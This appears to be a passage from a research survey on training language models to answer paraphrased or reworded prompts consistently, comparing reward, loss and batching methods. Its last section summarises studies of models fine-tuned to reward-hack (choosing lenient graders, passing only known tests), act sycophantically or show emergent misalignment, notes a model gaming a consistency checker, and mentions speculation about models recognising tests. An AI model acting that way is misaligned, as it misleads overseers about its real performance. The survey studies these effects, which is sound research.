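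Zhao and colleagues trained on 700 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks, and tested on 56 others with ten wordings of each instruction. They measured pairwise consistency, using GPT-4 to judge whether two answers match.

| Model | Original (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Reworded instructions (%) | Both stages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 64.9 | 70.9 | 77.5 | 83.0 |
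| Vicuna-13B | 79.6 | 80.2 | 82.7 | 83.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.4 | 77.0 | 79.2 | 81.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 71.5 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 81.0 |

The best of these small models slightly surpassed GPT-4, which scored 83.0%. On average, ordinary fine-tuning added 7.4 points, rewording the instructions added another 3.0, and preference training added 3.4. The gain from preference training may partly reflect longer training, because this second stage made three more passes through the data and no control model received three extra passes of ordinary fine-tuning.

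The quality of the grading mattered. When the original Vicuna-13B graded instead of the fine-tuned version, the final model's word overlap with the reference answers fell to 39.6, below the 41.3 reached without preference training. All four models date from 2023, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Rewarding equal entropy

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm first used for mathematical reasoning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, training makes the first answer more likely and the third less likely. A KL penalty can keep the model close to its original behaviour.

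In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (December 2025), Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta applied GRPO to groups of answers to equivalent prompts. Their prompts were real users' questions about jobs and investments, each in a male and a female version. One example asks which colleges to choose for a master's degree in AI and ends with either "I am a boy" or "I am a girl". The two versions state different facts about the user, so they are not paraphrases, but the researchers argue that the answers should be equally informative.

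The reward has two parts:

reward = α × information + β × stability, where α + β = 1

The information score is the Shannon entropy of the answer's text, −Σ p(v) log p(v), rescaled to between 0 and 1, where p(v) is the share of the text's symbols that are v. Entropy is high when a text uses many different symbols about equally often. The stability score is higher when the answers to the two versions have similar entropies.

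Prabhune and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with LoRA for 250 steps. The gap in average entropy between the male and female versions fell from 0.06 to zero on job questions and from 0.21 to 0.03 on investment questions. But neither gap was statistically significant before training (p = 0.07 and p = 0.16), so there was little clear inconsistency to remove. Of the 51 individual questions in the paper's tables, three had a significant gap before training and two others had one afterwards, each about the number that chance alone would produce.

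A bigger problem is that equal entropy does not mean equal content. Compare these two answers:

- "Pay off the loan before you invest."
- "Invest before you pay off the loan."

Both answers have an entropy of 3.86 bits if the symbols are characters and 2.81 bits if they are words. The gap is therefore zero and the stability score is perfect, even though they give opposite advice. The information score is also misleading, since a random string of characters can have a higher entropy than a useful answer. The KL penalty discourages such strings but not contradictions.

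The researchers say the college recommendations became more similar after training, but they didn't measure whether answers agreed in meaning. They leave measures such as semantic similarity and factual overlap to future work. Their results therefore don't show that the trained model gives men and women the same advice.

Entropy is more useful when it measures how much the answers vary. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) builds on methods that sample many solutions to a problem and reward low entropy in the final answers. Contradictory answers raise this entropy. However, measuring the entropy requires a way to tell which answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but hard for paragraphs.

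### Entailment and vague answers

A reward based on entailment would handle the loan examples correctly. It could be 1 if each answer follows from the other and 0 otherwise. The two opposite recommendations would then get 0, while "Clear your debts first and buy shares later" and "Pay off the loan before you invest" would get 1.

However, a model could also earn the full reward by always replying "That depends on your circumstances". If another model chooses its answer at random, recommending repaying the loan 80% of the time and investing 20% of the time, two of its answers agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, whereas two vague answers always agree. Training that rewards only agreement therefore favours the vague answer. Rewarding entailment in only one direction would be worse, because a vague claim often follows from a specific one.

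Collapse to vague answers is harder to detect than collapse to one constant answer. A model could write "Several factors affect when to repay a loan" for one question and "Several factors affect which college to choose" for another. These answers differ and may both be true, but they don't help the person asking.

Models can also exploit the way a program checks consistency. *CLARity* (2025) tested a reward that used fixed text patterns to check whether a model's reasoning was consistent. The model learned to write shorter responses in a format that matched the patterns, and its accuracy fell by 11.4%.

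### Rewarding similar answers to paraphrases

In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards*, Hamman, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with true paraphrases. They studied systems that search for relevant documents before answering. Rewording a question can make such a system inconsistent by changing which documents it finds or how the model uses them.

For each question, the model writes four answers to each of six paraphrases. Each answer's reward is its average similarity to only three answers for other paraphrases, because comparing every pair would be slow. GRPO then ranks the four answers to each paraphrase against one another.

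The similarity measure is BLEU, which counts shared words and short phrases, so it is a crude substitute for comparing meaning. The version used for longer answers counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It scores the two opposite loan recommendations at 0.82 out of 1, and the two replies that agree but share no words at zero.

The method nevertheless improved agreement in meaning, as judged by another language model. The table shows results before and after training on two sets of open-ended questions, ELI5 and Natural Questions. The reward used only similarity and a small KL penalty, without any correct answers. For the last column, the model received the same documents with every paraphrase.

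| Test and model | Judged accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) | Agreement, same documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5, Llama 3.1 8B | 74 → 78 | 62.8 → 72.7 | 74.2 → 80.8 |
| Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 61 → 59 | 53.2 → 59.3 | 68.2 → 75.5 |
| ELI5, Qwen2.5 3B | 38 → 58 | 35.3 → 42.8 | 62.3 → 67.5 |

The paper gives no margins of error, so the small changes in Llama's accuracy may be noise. Qwen's gain of 20 points looks less impressive given that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 increased the untrained model's accuracy from 38% to 52%.

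To test whether the model was only learning uniform wording, Hamman and colleagues replaced BLEU with BERTScore, which counts synonyms as similar. On Natural Questions, word overlap between answers fell from 22.8 to 18.5, but judged agreement stayed about the same (59.3% with BLEU and 60.1% with BERTScore). The gains therefore do not seem to depend on identical phrasing. BERTScore used 37% more GPU power. The researchers suggest entailment-based rewards as future work.

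They also tested whether the model had learned stock answers that suited only its training data. Training on Natural Questions raised agreement on ELI5 from 62.8% to 69.5% with no loss of accuracy. Training on ELI5 raised agreement on Natural Questions from 53.2% to 56.8%, but accuracy fell from 61% to 57%. These results suggest that the model didn't collapse to stock answers, but they don't rule out vagueness, because a judge may accept a vague answer as factually correct. Training also limited answers to 64 tokens, which is short for "long-form" questions.

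An accuracy reward helps when correct answers are available. Before training, Qwen gave exactly the right answer 42.0% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and its judged agreement was 73.0%. Training on agreement alone raised these figures to 51.5% and 79.0%, training on accuracy alone raised them to 54.0% and 75.0%, and training with both rewards raised them to 60.0% and 81.8%.

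Without correct answers to compare against, the reward is a poor indicator of when training has gone wrong, because weakening the KL penalty always raises the reward. Hamman and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty's strength by judged accuracy on separate questions. Warning signs include shorter or less varied answers, and word overlap that rises while the answers agree less in meaning.

Faulty paraphrases are a risk here, as in supervised training. In one case, a language model reworded a question about a person's nationality as one about their ethnic background. On HotpotQA, the untrained system answered 36.4% of paraphrases correctly when the paraphrasing model had seen the correct answer, and 27.4% when it hadn't. The paraphrases of the open-ended questions were all written without access to the answers. The paper says their meaning did not drift, but gives no measurements.

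### Rewarding agreement on final answers

Much of the related work from late 2025 and 2026 uses problems with short final answers. The model can reason freely, and a program compares only the final answers.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) takes the majority answer to a reworded question as the target for the original question, and vice versa. *Self-Harmony* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses one target for both wordings. It scores each answer by the harmonic mean of its frequencies p and q under the two wordings, 2pq / (p + q), which is low if either frequency is low. Suppose a wrong answer appears 70% of the time under one wording and 5% under the other, while the correct answer appears 30% of the time under both. The wrong answer has the higher sum (0.75 against 0.60), but the correct answer has the higher harmonic mean (0.30 against 0.09).

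With this target, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K arithmetic rose from 60.5% to 91.6%, and Qwen3-4B's on MATH500 rose from 60.2% to 78.5%. The models trained on the test questions without the answers, so these figures do not measure performance on new questions. The method also assumes that wrong answers change with the wording, so it would strongly favor a popular misconception that appears 70% of the time under both wordings.

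Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Interrogation*, reduce the reward for constant answers by including input changes that should reverse the answer. If a model says that the boy in a picture is to the left of the cat, it should say the opposite when the picture is flipped, so a model that always answers "True" fails.

Their method also pairs answers in the way that exposes the most inconsistency. If a model guesses randomly between True and False, with 16 answers sampled for each version, this pairing gives an average reward of about 0.14, compared with 0.5 for random pairing. On four spatial reasoning tasks, models trained with this reward were nearly as accurate as models trained with correct answers. However, a model that always confused left and right would still earn the full reward, because its two wrong answers would be opposite.

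Rewarding correct answers closes this loophole. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) rewards a model for choosing the same answer when the options are reordered, and separately for being correct. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) goes further and gives a bonus for agreement between two views of an image only if both answers are correct.

When no correct answers are available, other models can provide a partial check. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared three rewards on math problems. Rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer raised its MATH-500 score by 1.5 points, compared with 4.5 points for matching the consensus of other models and 5.5 for matching the correct answer. The likely reason is that a model tends to repeat its own systematic errors, while different models share fewer of them. The experiment used repeated attempts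 at one wording, but this explanation also applies to paraphrases.

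## How the methods compare under the same conditions

The papers described so far report their gains on measures that cannot be converted into one another, so their results do not show which method works best. The main result is a smaller spread of accuracy across templates for PAFT, higher pairwise consistency for the Flip-Flop method, and a smaller drop in score on altered requests for PPCL.

The models and tests differ too. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B on paraphrases chosen for difficulty, and counts a question as correct only if the model answers every valid paraphrase correctly. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains guard models, which screen text for unsafe content, to give paraphrases the same score. A method that does well on one of these tasks could do badly on the other.

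The choice of baseline can matter even more. *RoParQ* measures its gains against the untuned model, so they include whatever ordinary fine-tuning would have achieved. Qiang and colleagues measure PPCL's gains against a model already fine-tuned on the task.

### The controlled comparison

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, removed most of these differences by applying several training methods to the same models and data. They used two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, and two larger ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. None had been trained to follow instructions. They updated all the weights of the small models and used LoRA for the larger ones.

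The training data came from 48 datasets, with up to 10,240 examples from each. The 11 test datasets covered types of task that were not in the training data, such as deciding whether one text follows from another or what a pronoun refers to. Each dataset had several human-written templates. For example, one template for a test dataset includes the instruction "Select the most plausible cause", while in another the user is hesitating between two options and wants help choosing.

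Four of the methods use only the ordinary loss and differ in how they group the templates into batches, the sets of examples that the model processes together:

- **Single template:** each dataset has one template throughout.
- **Shuffled:** examples and templates are mixed at random.
- **All in one batch:** every version of an example goes into the same batch.
- **One at a time:** each batch uses a single template, as in PAFT, and later batches repeat the examples with other templates.

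The other two methods were PPCL, which penalises differences between output probabilities, and CoIN, which aligns hidden states. Both need templates with the same expected answer, so Sadrieh and Štefánik gave them the largest group of such templates for each dataset.

The main score was Rouge-L, which measures how much of the reference answer appears in the model's answer in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell below gives the average score over all templates, then the score with the worst template for each dataset.

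| Training | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single template | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.639 / 0.519 | 0.634 / 0.416 |
| Shuffled | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.642 / 0.458 | 0.668 / 0.485 |
| All in one batch | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.648 / 0.464 | 0.655 / 0.467 |
| One at a time | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.645 / 0.493 | 0.653 / 0.462 |
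| PPCL | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.649 / 0.470 | 0.659 / 0.480 |
| CoIN | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.643 / 0.530 | 0.673 / 0.480 |

Training on several templates helped the small models. With one template per batch, the worst-template score rose from 0.210 to 0.363 on Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 on Qwen3 0.6B. Multi-template training also takes more steps, but that explains only part of the gain. Training the single-template models for five passes instead of one raised their worst-template scores to only 0.242 and 0.354.

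PPCL and CoIN rarely beat these simpler methods. The clearest exceptions are on the 8B models. CoIN had the highest average on Qwen3 8B, by 0.005, and the highest worst-template score on Llama 3.1 8B. PPCL had the highest average on Llama 3.1 8B, by 0.001. Llama 3.1 8B was the only model where most multi-template methods lowered the worst-template score. It was already fairly steady across templates after single-template training, so there was less to gain.

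Sadrieh and Štefánik recommend using one template per batch or shuffled batches, and say that putting all templates in one batch underperforms. Their worst-template scores don't clearly support that claim. On this measure, putting all templates in one batch did slightly better than using one template per batch on three of the four models, although it lowered the best-template score on both small models.

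Giving an untrained model four solved examples in the prompt was competitive only on Qwen3 8B, where it scored 0.660 on average and 0.469 with the worst template. On Llama 3.2 1B, it scored 0.192 and 0.056. The examples came from the test datasets and included the correct answers, which gave this approach an advantage over training.

Even after training, scores depended heavily on the choice of template. Averaged over the four models, the gap between the best and worst templates was 57% of the average score with single-template training. Based on the paper's raw scores, it was between about 40% and 47% with all the multi-template methods.

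### How the scoring changes the ranking

The researchers also measured rank accuracy, which is how often the model assigns the correct option a higher probability than the others, without generating any text. On Llama 3.2 1B, the "one template per batch" method raised worst-template rank accuracy only from 40.3% to 41.8%, although the corresponding Rouge-L score rose by 0.153. The "all in one batch" method had the highest worst-template Rouge-L score but the lowest worst-template rank accuracy, at 35.0%.

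Much of the gain probably came from learning to write answers in the expected form. That is useful in practice, but it differs from learning to choose the same option whatever the wording. Sadrieh and Štefánik prefer Rouge-L because people use these models to generate answers, and because rank accuracy can hide changes in what a model writes. Rank accuracy also barely separated the methods on Qwen3 8B, where their averages were all within 0.3 points.

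PPCL looks better by rank accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B, where it had the highest average (58.7%) and the highest worst-template accuracy (48.7%), compared with 54.5% and 45.8% for single-template training. This is the best result for an added loss in the comparison, but it did not recur on the other three models.

### Why the added losses did not carry over

To find out why PPCL and CoIN helped so little, Sadrieh and Štefánik measured the quantities that the two losses are meant to change, both on new examples from the training tasks and on the unseen tasks.

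For PPCL, the quantity is the JS divergence between the model's outputs under different templates. On Llama 3.2 1B, the divergence at the start of the answer was:

| Training | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single template | 0.109 | 0.070 |
| Shuffled | 0.032 | 0.084 |
| PPCL | 0.024 | 0.088 |

PPCL had the lowest divergence on familiar tasks, but shuffled training achieved most of the same reduction. On unseen tasks, PPCL had the highest divergence of any method. The pattern was weaker on Llama 3.1 8B, and on the Qwen models PPCL did not have the lowest divergence even on familiar tasks.

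For CoIN, the researchers took the similarity between the hidden states for two versions of one example and subtracted the similarity between those for different examples. At the last token of the answer, the difference was 0.74 to 0.79 with CoIN and at most 0.063 with any other method. At the last token of the prompt, where the model has to start answering, CoIN's advantage was at most 0.03 on the Qwen models, and some of the simpler methods scored higher than CoIN on the Llama models.

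This may be because CoIN compares hidden states after the model has read the correct answer, and its contrasting examples always have different answers. The model can therefore reduce the loss by encoding the answer it has just read, without learning that two prompts mean the same thing.

An experiment in Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, suggests that applying the loss to the last token of the prompt is not enough to raise scores. This improved alignment at that token, increasing the difference to 0.61 on both small models, from 0.21 and 0.08. But the average score barely changed on Llama 3.2 1B and fell by 4.4 points on Qwen3 0.6B, even though models with better-aligned prompts tended to score higher across methods.

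### When templates call for opposite changes

The researchers also looked at how the templates interact during training. For each parameter, a gradient gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss. Gradients from different templates can have opposite directions for the same parameter, and averaging them then cancels part of both.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and training on one example would change them as follows:

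| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Template A | +4 | +3 |
| Template B | +4 | −2 |
| Average | +4 | +0.5 |

The two templates change the first parameter in the same direction and the second in opposite directions, so the sign conflict is 50%. The separate changes have lengths of 5 and 4.47, which average 4.74, but the averaged change has a length of only 4.03. Averaging therefore cancels about 15% of the length, nearly all of it in the second parameter.

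Sadrieh and Štefánik measured how much the gradients from different templates conflicted when the two Llama models were trained with all templates in one batch. Gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs for 57% of the parameters in the 1B model and 64% of the trainable parameters in the 8B model. Averaging the gradients across templates reduced their size by 18% to 20%. The conflict was greatest in the earliest layers, which depend most on the exact wording. In the 8B model, it fell by about 23 percentage points from the first layer to the last.

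They argue that this conflict is why putting all templates in one batch works less well. The percentages make the conflict look larger than it is, because a parameter counts as conflicting when even one template's gradient differs in sign from the others. If the signs were random, five templates would conflict on 94% of parameters, so 57% to 64% reflects considerable agreement. Different examples under one template would also produce conflicting gradients, and the researchers do not compare that conflict with the conflict between templates. Putting all templates in one batch also gives high worst-template scores, which is further reason to doubt that the conflict does much harm.

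### Variation within individual questions

The thesis also measures how much variation on individual questions the template averages hide. For each question, it takes the gap between the best and worst template, then averages these gaps over the dataset. It compares the result with the gap between the templates' average scores:

interaction share = 1 − (gap between template averages ÷ average gap within questions)

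If the scores for a typical question differ by 0.50 between its best and worst templates, but the template averages differ by only 0.23, then comparing only the averages misses 54% of the variation within questions. That was also the average share across the thesis's models and datasets.

The interaction share exceeded 70% on ANLI and WiC. On HellaSwag it was only 15%, because a few templates worked badly for nearly every question. Some of the variation may come from guessing, since a model that guessed would also have a high interaction share, with its best template changing from question to question.

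### Merging the gradients

Sadrieh developed two methods to reduce the conflict between templates. Both calculate a separate gradient for each template and then combine them. The first, Prompt-TIES, has three steps:

1. **Trim.** For each template, set the smallest 20% of the gradient's entries to zero.
2. **Choose a sign.** For each parameter, add up the remaining entries and keep the sign of the total.
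3. **Average.** Use only the entries that have the chosen sign.

In the two-parameter example, suppose trimming removes nothing. The entries for the second parameter add up to +1, so the method keeps the positive entry, +3, instead of using the average of +0.5. The result is (+4, +3), the same as the change for template A alone. Instead of trimming, Prompt-DARE drops 20% of the entries at random and scales up the rest to compensate.

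The next table shows the average Rouge-L score, followed by the variance of each question's score across templates. The variance covers only questions the model answered acceptably under at least one template. If answers were scored only as right or wrong, a question's variance would be 0.25 if half of the templates led to right answers and 0.09 if nine out of ten did.

| Training | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
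|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 0.522 / 0.114 | 0.548 / 0.124 | 0.658 / 0.031 | 0.599 / 0.033 |
| One at a time | 0.540 / 0.115 | 0.539 / 0.124 | 0.649 / 0.029 | 0.580 / 0.033 |
| All in one batch | 0.504 / 0.119 | 0.547 / 0.111 | 0.640 / 0.034 | 0.561 / 0.034 |
| PPCL | 0.521 / 0.124 | 0.511 / 0.143 | 0.655 / 0.022 | 0.569 / 0.036 |
| CoIN | 0.510 / 0.119 | 0.545 / 0.130 | 0.643 / 0.035 | 0.594 / 0.030 |
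| Prompt-TIES | 0.500 / 0.067 | 0.541 / 0.056 | 0.643 / 0.026 | 0.550 / 0.034 |
| Prompt-DARE | 0.481 / 0.063 | 0.540 / 0.056 | 0.637 / 0.029 | 0.546 / 0.033 |

On the small models, the merging methods roughly halved the variance within questions. Prompt-TIES was only slightly less accurate than all in one batch, the method it builds on, but it scored 0.040 below one at a time on Llama 3.2 1B. It also did not fix bad templates, with a worst-template score of 0.304 on that model, compared with 0.369 for one at a time.

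Lower variance can also come from consistent errors. Sadrieh examined six questions on which the shuffled model's answers varied most. Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template for four of them, but one of those answers was wrong. The variance score does not penalise this because it excludes questions that the model gets wrong under every template.

The advantage largely disappeared on the 8B models. Sadrieh suspects that LoRA is the cause, because earlier research found that separate LoRA updates are hard to combine parameter by parameter. But only these larger models were trained with LoRA, so their size could also be the reason. Merging requires enough memory to hold one gradient per template, so Sadrieh split the gradients across several processors.

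The thesis also found that adding templates helped more than searching for a single good one, though the gains shrank as the number of templates grew. The two small models shared the same best template on only about 30% of the datasets.

Unlike the later paper, the thesis favours shuffled batches, which had the highest average on three of the four models. Some scores for the same method also differ greatly between the two. With all templates in one batch, Llama 3.2 1B's worst-template score was 0.289 in the thesis and 0.379 in the paper. The thesis used only templates with the same expected answer, but the paper found that this restriction barely affected shuffled training. Small differences between batching methods are weak evidence, because the significance tests resample the test questions and do not measure how much the scores would change if the models were retrained.

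### Two comparisons with methods that need no training

The comparison should also include methods that make answers more stable with fewer resources than training. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They changed only the prompt format, such as spacing, capital letters and option labels.

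LoRA training on varied formats gave the highest accuracy, as expected, since it was the main method that learned from correct answers. But it significantly reduced the best-to-worst gap on only one of the eight models. It made no clear difference on six and widened the gap on one. The baseline was a model without fine-tuning, given two solved examples in the prompt, so the test does not show whether training on varied formats works better than training on a single format. Adding PPCL's JS term to LoRA training lowered accuracy and widened the gap in the models for which the researchers report results.

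Batch Calibration, a correction that requires no training, did better and narrowed the gap on six models. It takes the average log-probability of each answer over a batch of questions and subtracts it from that answer's log-probability on each question. If a format makes the model favour "Yes" on every question, this removes the preference. The method works poorly when most of the correct answers are "Yes". When Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct for 90% of the examples, its performance fell more than that of any other method.

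The results also depended heavily on the training data. Models trained on a general instruction dataset instead of examples from the test tasks were less accurate than the untrained baseline. As in the controlled comparison, the scoring method also mattered. The standard deviation of Gemma 2 9B's accuracy across formats was 16 points when the model wrote out its answers, but 1.5 points when a program chose the most probable option.

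Larger models were steadier even without extra training. On ten of the tasks, the average best-to-worst gap was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Taking a majority vote over several formats reduced the gap to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, but required running the model several times per question.

In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) searched for the typing errors and word replacements in a task's instruction that did the most damage. They then tried to undo that damage in Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large on three classification tasks. The table shows how much each method reduced the relative drop in accuracy.

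| Method | Reduction in the drop (%) |
|---|---|
| Majority vote over several versions of the instruction | 33.3 |
| Training to align hidden states | 33.8 |
| Asking the model to repair the instruction | 41.7 |
| Asking it repeatedly | 44.3 |
| Training the model to repair instructions, then asking repeatedly | 59.2 |

The alignment method used LoRA to bring the hidden states for damaged instructions closer to those for clean ones. It did better than asking an untrained model for repairs when words had been replaced, but much worse on typing errors, where it left a drop of 5.3% compared with 1.6% for a single repair. Each instruction also needs repairing only once, however many questions use it.

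This test uses damaged instructions rather than true paraphrases. One, from the examples given to the model, begins "Uncovering whether the made coupling of condemns revealed entailment", where the clean version asks about a pair of sentences.

### What the comparisons leave out

None of the controlled comparisons includes self-distillation, a consistency reward or a student trained on a stronger teacher's answers, so there is no direct evidence on how these methods would rank against paraphrase training. All the trained models have 9 billion parameters or fewer. Most of the test answers are short, and long answers may vary in ways these tests don't measure.

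PPCL and CoIN might also do better with more tuning. Sadrieh and Štefánik chose a learning rate for each method and model, but they took CoIN's other settings from the CoIN paper. They tuned the weight of PPCL's extra term only on the small models. On Qwen3 0.6B, PPCL's average score changed little when that weight varied between 0.1 and 10. Other losses of the same two kinds might behave differently.

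The final table compares what each family of methods requires. The "Weights" column shows whether a developer needs direct access to the model's weights or can use a service that accepts only example answers. The results in the evidence column come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Paraphrases | Correct answers | Teacher | Weights | Training cost | Strongest evidence | Known failure |
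|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on paraphrases or templates | Yes | Yes | No | No | Low | Sadrieh and Štefánik: worst-template score up from 0.210 to 0.363 on a 1B model | Wrong labels when a paraphrase changes the answer |
| Merging template gradients | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Medium; one gradient per template | *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*: variance within questions roughly halved on two small models | Little benefit on 8B models with LoRA |
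| Stronger teacher | Yes | Optional | Another model | No | Low to medium; mostly teacher calls | Raj and colleagues: about 3 points of entailment beyond ordinary fine-tuning | Copies the teacher's errors; can damage other abilities |
| Pooling the model's own answers | Yes | No, except to choose a version | Same model | Yes | Medium; several templates per question | Hejabi and colleagues: pairwise consistency up from 66.9% to 78.5% | Reinforces a wrong majority; can collapse |
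| Matching the answer to a clean prompt | No; clean and altered prompts | No | Same model | Only if on-policy | Low offline, higher on-policy | Han and colleagues: a hint's effect down from 9.7 to 2.4 points | No gain on paraphrases when tested; can damage mathematics |
| Loss on output probabilities | Yes | Usually, to prevent collapse | No | Yes | Medium | Qiang and colleagues: smaller drops than with the same altered data alone | Gains may not reach new tasks |
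| Loss on hidden states | Yes, or clean and altered prompts | For CoIN, but not activation training | No, or a frozen copy | Yes | Medium | Yan and colleagues: 1.5 to 4.4 points more accuracy on altered instructions than with the same data alone | Can align states without making answers more consistent |
| Reward for agreement | Yes | Optional | No | Yes | High; many sampled answers | Hamman and colleagues: judged agreement on ELI5 up from 62.8% to 72.7% | Can reward vague or superficially similar answers |

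## When training for agreement strengthens wrong or unwanted behaviour

All the methods compared so far reward agreement between answers to equivalent inputs. *Position*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, argues for making consistency a much more general training goal. Experiments published the same year show that training for consistency can reinforce a model's bad behaviour as well as its good behaviour.

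### The case for consistency as a general goal

Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can miss faults that appear only across several answers. If a user says "I think it's B" and the model agrees, the reply may look reasonable. The fault becomes clear when another user says "I think it's C" about the same question and the model agrees again.

*Position* therefore proposes scoring answers in groups. A developer chooses a relation between inputs and a relation that should then hold between their outputs. The score is −1 if the inputs satisfy their relation but the outputs don't satisfy theirs, and 0 otherwise. The rule for paraphrases is an invariance, because rewording the input should not change the answer. The framework also covers equivariance, where a change to the input should change the answer in a matching way. For example, a model that learns a new fact should start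 to reject statements that contradict it.

Such a score often doesn't require known correct answers, and checking whether two answers agree is usually easier than writing a good one. The researchers think that one general procedure could reduce sycophancy, bias and factual contradictions, and also train models to describe their own behaviour accurately.

They don't want models to be perfectly consistent, and they leave open how often consistency training would make a model too rigid. They also discuss a more speculative objection, that strong pressure to behave consistently everywhere could lead a model to form a stable representation of itself. Such a model might be better at recognising when someone is testing it. They reply that a model that describes itself reliably should be easier to audit. They base their case on argument and earlier studies, not new experiments.

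### Consistency training on models that misbehave

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, David Demitri Africa and Arathi Mani of the UK AI Security Institute fine-tuned open models to misbehave, applied consistency training, and measured whether the misbehaviour rose or fell. They created 108 misbehaving models, covering four kinds of misbehaviour. For each kind, they used five random seeds for each of five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and one seed for each of two models with 70 billion.

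- **Reward hacking** means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The tests included choosing a lenient grader and writing code that passes only the known test cases.
- **Emergent misalignment** is broad bad behaviour that follows from training on a narrow harmful task. These models learned to give risky financial advice, and then answered unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.
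- **Sycophancy** here means confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. The training examples contained only users who were right.
- **Spurious correlation** means relying on a misleading clue. The models learned from restaurant reviews in which the word "ambiance" went with a positive rating, and the test reversed that pattern.

The researchers then applied seven methods, which differ in what they ask the model to agree with.

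| Method | What the model learns from | Different versions of the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The most probable of three sampled answers, adjusted for length | No |
| Diverse decoding | The best of three answers generated in different ways, as ranked by another model | No |
| Self-refinement | Its revision of its own draft | No |
| Self-rewarding | One answer, with the model's own score attached | No |
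| Multi-view | Its plain answer, if this matches its answer in another format | Yes, different answer formats |
| Bias-augmented training | Its output for a clean prompt | Yes, clean and altered |
| Activation training | Its hidden states for a clean prompt | Yes, clean and altered |

Only the last three compare equivalent inputs, and none of those three uses paraphrases. The other four use samples or self-assessments for a single question. The study therefore covers consistency training in a broad sense and provides little direct evidence about training on reworded questions.

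The next table shows the average change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, for the models with up to 20 billion parameters.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
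| Multi-view | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Bias-augmented training | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Activation training | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |

Across all methods and model sizes, emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%. Spurious correlation fell in half of the runs, the rate expected by chance, and sycophancy fell in only 25%. Africa and Mani describe the other 75% of sycophancy runs as increases, although that figure would also include any runs with no change. Results varied widely between runs. For example, diverse decoding reduced reward hacking by an average of 27.7 points, with a standard deviation of 28.6 points.

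The largest changes, from bias-augmented and activation training, may partly reflect damage to the models. After training with these two methods, models scored 26% and 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A model that has lost most of its abilities might stop reward hacking because it can no longer carry out the hack. For the other five methods, the paper's MMLU figures conflict. The same 482 runs average 52% when grouped by method and 33% when grouped by model, so it is hard to tell how much each method damaged the models.

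Training that reduced one fault could make the models less safe in another way. The average score on StrongREJECT, which measures compliance with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs. The main text describes higher scores as worse, but one passage in the appendix describes them as safer.

### Whether selection is to blame

Several consistency methods sample a few answers and train on the highest-scoring one. Africa and Mani prove that the effect of this selection depends on whether bad answers tend to score higher or lower than good ones.

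Suppose 30% of a model's answers are bad and it trains on the highest-scoring answer of every three it samples. If bad answers always score higher than good ones, the chosen answer is good only when all three are good, which happens 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time, so 65.7% of the chosen answers are bad. If good answers always score higher, the chosen answer is bad only when all three are bad, which happens 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. If the score is unrelated to whether an answer is bad, 30% of the chosen answers are bad however many the model samples.

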